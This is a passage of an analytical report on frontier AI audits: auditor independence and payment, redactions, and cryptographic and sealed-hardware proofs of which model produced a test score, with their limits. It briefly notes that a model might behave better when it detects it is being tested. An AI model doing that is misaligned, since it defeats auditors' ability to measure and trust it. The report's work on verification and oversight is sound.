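Another suggestion is to divide the most sensitive information among several auditors. This would limit the damage from any single leak, but it would also make abstraction errors more likely. One auditor might approve the filters and another the contractor platforms, without either knowing that the filters did not run on those platforms. Someone on the team would still need to understand how the parts work together.

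Companies can also use secrecy to control what readers learn. Amodei has said that Anthropic would not redact a finding from its embedded evaluators merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards was still wary and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois's new law, by contrast, lets a company redact the audit report before the state receives it.

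### Payment by the company

Brundage and colleagues see a serious problem with companies paying their own auditors, but they would ban this only from AAL-3 upwards, so both of the levels they recommend for now would allow it. At AAL-2, auditors would have to spread their income across several clients, disclose their terms of work and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and jobs at the companies.

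In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, all paying equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take on other work, if it created no new conflicts of interest.

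The paper called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Auditors funded this way would not fear losing a client, but they would still depend on the developer for access.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of auditors that did poor work. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because repeat audits would show how often an auditor passes companies that should fail.

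### High confidence in a weak standard

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is, not how demanding the standard was. In principle, an auditor could reach AAL-3 and report that a company's safeguards were terrible, or that the company had followed a framework that required almost nothing. Companies would be tempted to advertise the level in either case, just as some already describe a certified management system as a certified model.

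Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these audits do not yet have agreed detailed criteria. They want the goals to stay fixed while the methods change with the technology, and they would let experts write criteria for risks that existing rules do not cover. This flexibility would make it harder for companies to tailor their preparation to a checklist, but two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same evidence. They suggest measuring how often that happens. If auditors regularly disagree, the criteria are not yet reliable enough to support a pass or a fail.

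Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warn that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most, citing the narrow scope of New York City's hiring audits. Brundage and colleagues' four categories are much broader, though they deliberately leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

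According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, also argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe and that audits need to change what companies do. Homewood and colleagues address this most directly by asking companies to decide in advance what a failed review would delay. However, a company that chose their minimalist version could fail the review and still release its model without delay.

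Brundage and colleagues rely more on outside pressure. They hope customers and insurers will prefer audited companies, and they want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. Companies that sell AI to hospitals or armies would then have a strong reason to fix what their auditors found, but a developer that kept its most capable models for internal use would have much less. Brundage and colleagues accept that market pressure may not be enough without regulation.

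## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of what was run

An auditor who tests a model usually has to take the developer's word that customers get the same one. If the developer changes the model after the test, the results may no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that proving which version is running is commercially useful and appears feasible with current methods. Brundage and colleagues rely on cryptographic records of this kind at their highest assurance level.

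The difficulty is to prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Researchers combine hash commitments, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs to do this.

### Committing to a model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single number among the billions in a model's weights gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the weights, or to find two files with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model, which cryptographers call a commitment, and cannot later pass off a different model as the original.

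Auditors can commit to their test questions in the same way. If they publish a hash of the questions before the test and the questions themselves years later, readers can confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

If Google had published a hash of Gemini 3 Pro with its safety evaluations, an investigator in the Deep Think dispute with access to Google's servers could have compared it with a hash of the model running on 12 February. The published hash alone would not have shown outsiders which model was answering their questions.

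A hash also doesn't show whether a change was a harmless correction or a month of extra training, since either one produces a completely different hash. Someone still has to decide which changes need a new audit.

### A hidden test on sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a processor. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter a program while it runs there.

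Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is in the sealed area. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The checker compares this hash with the one they expect and confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these tools to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The protocol then works as follows:

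1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program. The software that will run in the sealed area is public, so anyone can calculate what its hash should be.
2. The sealed area starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a message containing the key and the hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this message. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring program, so that only the sealed area can read them.
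4. The software hashes the model and the test, runs the test and produces a single score, say 488 refusals out of 500.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the two hashes, and the software publishes it in a public log. The model's hash in the log is the developer's commitment.
6. Months later, a user opens a session with the released model, which also runs in a sealed area. The software there hashes the weights that the developer has loaded and stops if they don't match the log.
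7. The user receives each answer with a signed message that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

If the model gives a dangerous answer despite its good score, the user can show the regulator which audited model produced it. The auditor could then look for a weakness in the test.

| Party | What the protocol protects it from | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An auditor who copies the weights | The chip maker and the public software |
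| Auditor | A developer who studies the questions or invents a score | The chip maker and the public software |
| Regulator | An auditor who quietly changes the agreed test | The chip maker, the public software and its own judgement of the test |
| User | A developer who swaps the model after the audit | The chip maker, the public software and the people who chose the test |

In the prototype, AWS supplied the sealed hardware, so everyone had to trust Amazon, which would be a poor arrangement for an audit of Amazon's own models. The protocol also can't stop users from learning something about the weights by studying many answers, a risk for any model open to the public.

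### Checking a secret calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor can rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip maker. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5. The proof shows that someone ran the program correctly, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In an AI audit, the weights are the secret numbers and the model's answer is the published result. The proof also shows that the weights match the developer's cryptographic commitment.

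It may seem impossible to check billions of calculations without repeating them, but random checks make it much easier. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a company multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 10), and calculates

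B × r = (5 + 60, 7 + 80) = (65, 87)

A × (65, 87) = (65 + 174, 195 + 348) = (239, 543)

C × r = (19 + 220, 43 + 500) = (239, 543).

The last two results agree, as they must if C is correct. If the company had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would have ended in 553. A wrong answer can pass the check with an unlucky choice of r, but it is very unlikely to pass with several. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, whereas this check takes three million.

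The checker in this example can see all the numbers. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks on numbers the company has committed to but not revealed. They can also derive the "random" choices from a hash of those commitments, which lets the company produce the proof alone without letting it pick checks it knows it will pass.

### From 46 minutes per token to 110 tokens per second

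*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove test scores with zkSNARKs, which are compact zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the person who made them. The developer proves that the model gave each of its answers to a test, then publishes the proofs with the hash of the model's weights. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same model.

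The method worked but was extremely slow. For a language model with only 250,000 weights, generating a proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. An answer of 100 tokens would have taken 77 hours on one machine, though several machines could have shared the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

Proofs for large models remained impractical for some time. The February 2026 paper *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than running the model.

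In November 2026 the overhead fell below a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

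Part of the gain comes from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of the model's weights per token. Razzaq (2026) adds in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system handles requests in batches after the model has answered. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, so a user would get the answer immediately and the proof a little later.

| | South and colleagues, 2024 | Attestable Audits, 2025 | FlashProve, 2026 |
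|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Language model | 250,000 weights | 8 billion weights, compressed | 400 billion weights |
| Speed | 1 token in 46 minutes | 1.84 tokens per second | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model normally on a GPU | Not reported | About 48 times the price | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
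| What the user checks | A proof, in under 3 seconds | A signature | A proof, in about 17 seconds |

The figure of 48 for Attestable Audits is the ratio of two prices that Schnabl and colleagues report, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the sealed area and $0.12 on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Their own overhead figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without a sealed area, and sealing the processor roughly doubles the cost again. They expect a version on GPUs with sealed areas to cost as little as five times the normal price.

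They also had to compress the model because of their hardware. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The protocol can certify that one model is a compressed version of another, so a company could audit the compressed one and release the original. This could make a test of dangerous abilities misleading, because the compressed model might fail at something the released model can do.

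FlashProve is already fast enough for some real tests. If an auditor asked 1,000 questions, each using about 1,000 tokens including the answer, proving would take about two and a half hours on one chip, and checking the proofs one after another would take nearly five. But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved transcripts millions of tokens long. The prototype is therefore much better suited to short questions than to tests of agents that work for hours.

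Proving every answer from a popular product would be very expensive, but a company could prove a random sample. At 72 times the normal GPU time, proving one answer in every thousand adds about 7% to the cost. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, the chance that 300 random checks would catch at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This works only if the provider has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones it must prove. A sample this small would also probably miss a substitution that affected only a few customers.

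Other systems use different methods, models and hardware, so their speeds are hard to compare. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers a language model's calculation from start to finish. The start-up Attestable, which is unconnected with Attestable Audits, claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that as of 12 August outsiders could not rerun the start-up's tests and did not know which proof system it used. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so other researchers can repeat its measurements.

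Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for much faster proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included a language model with 7 billion weights, but the sample could miss a small deviation. *TOPLOC* describes a system that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which other providers can verify. Verification requires the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

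FlashProve is not yet part of any product. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), says neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. That would have been an improvement on at least one bias audit published in New York, which used scores from a random number generator. But South and colleagues note that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If all 500 of the auditor's dangerous questions are in English, a model can refuse 488 of them and still answer the same questions in Welsh. The model might also behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

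A company may also run a test many times and prove only its best score. A proof of Grok 4.1 Thinking's narrow pass on lying, for example, would not have shown how many times xAI had run the test. A hidden test is harder to repeat in secret, because the auditor has to supply the questions each time. However, Schnabl and colleagues do not try to defend against someone who cuts the connection. A company that controlled the network might therefore be able to keep a bad score out of the public log, although the auditor would still know that the test had started.

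A hash of a model's weights does not cover the rest of the product. A company could test a model with strict instructions to refuse dangerous requests, then release it without them, and the hash would be the same. While Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms, it could still have supplied a valid proof of which weights produced each answer. A stronger system would commit to the model and the filters together and prove that both had run, but it would have revealed that the filters were off only if someone had asked for proofs on those platforms.

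Proving that a company is not using any other model is also much harder. Each proof covers one answer, and a developer could prove every answer it gives the public while its staff use a more capable, untested model internally. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. For this, they would need a complete list of the company's chips and a way to account for the work each one did. An inspector would probably have to visit the data centres, because a proof about one chip provides no information about a chip that the company left off the list.

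These tools cannot verify most promises about procedure. A reliable public log could show that a company tested a model before customers started using it, which would settle some disputes about dates. If a framework requires a committee to review the results, the members could also sign the log entry, but their signatures would not show that they had read the results or felt free to object.

### Trusting the chip and the code

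A flaw in the chip can undermine any protocol that relies on sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite demonstrated attacks that infer secrets from indirect signs of what the processor is doing, interfere with it while it runs, or make it misidentify where it has stored data in memory. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false score.

These attacks are more worrying in an audit because companies usually run their models on machines that they or their suppliers control. Anthropic has described using similar hardware to protect its model weights and its customers' data, a use in which the company wants the protection to work. A company being audited may instead have a reason to break it, and may have months alone with the machine. According to noze, the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

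The signed message identifies the chip's built-in software, so people checking signatures can reject chips that still have a known flaw. But they may have to doubt scores that those chips signed before researchers discovered the flaw.

An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers and accept the score only if all the results agreed. This would make the score more trustworthy but increase the risk of exposing the model's weights and the test questions. Suppose there are three kinds of chip, each with an independent 5% chance of a secret flaw that lets an attacker both forge scores and read the weights and questions. A false score would pass only if all three were flawed, a chance of about 0.01%. But a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights and questions, and the chance of such a flaw rises from 5% with one kind of chip to 14% with three.

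Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on chip makers, but people still have to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that their method is secure and to write one version of the checking program. The faster version for everyday use gave the same verdict as the Lean version on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the everyday code describe exactly the same system, and people have to compare them by hand.

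The program that creates FlashProve's proofs has no such formal checks. A mistake there should not make a false proof pass, since the checking program would still reject it, but it could reveal information about the weights. Mistakes in the checks that a proof must pass are more dangerous for an audit. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI tool found a critical error in a library for OpenVM, a general system for proving that a program ran correctly. The error let a dishonest user prove certain false mathematical statements. OpenVM's developers have fixed it, but a similar error in audit software could let a company prove a score that its model never achieved, and the proof would look valid until someone found the error.
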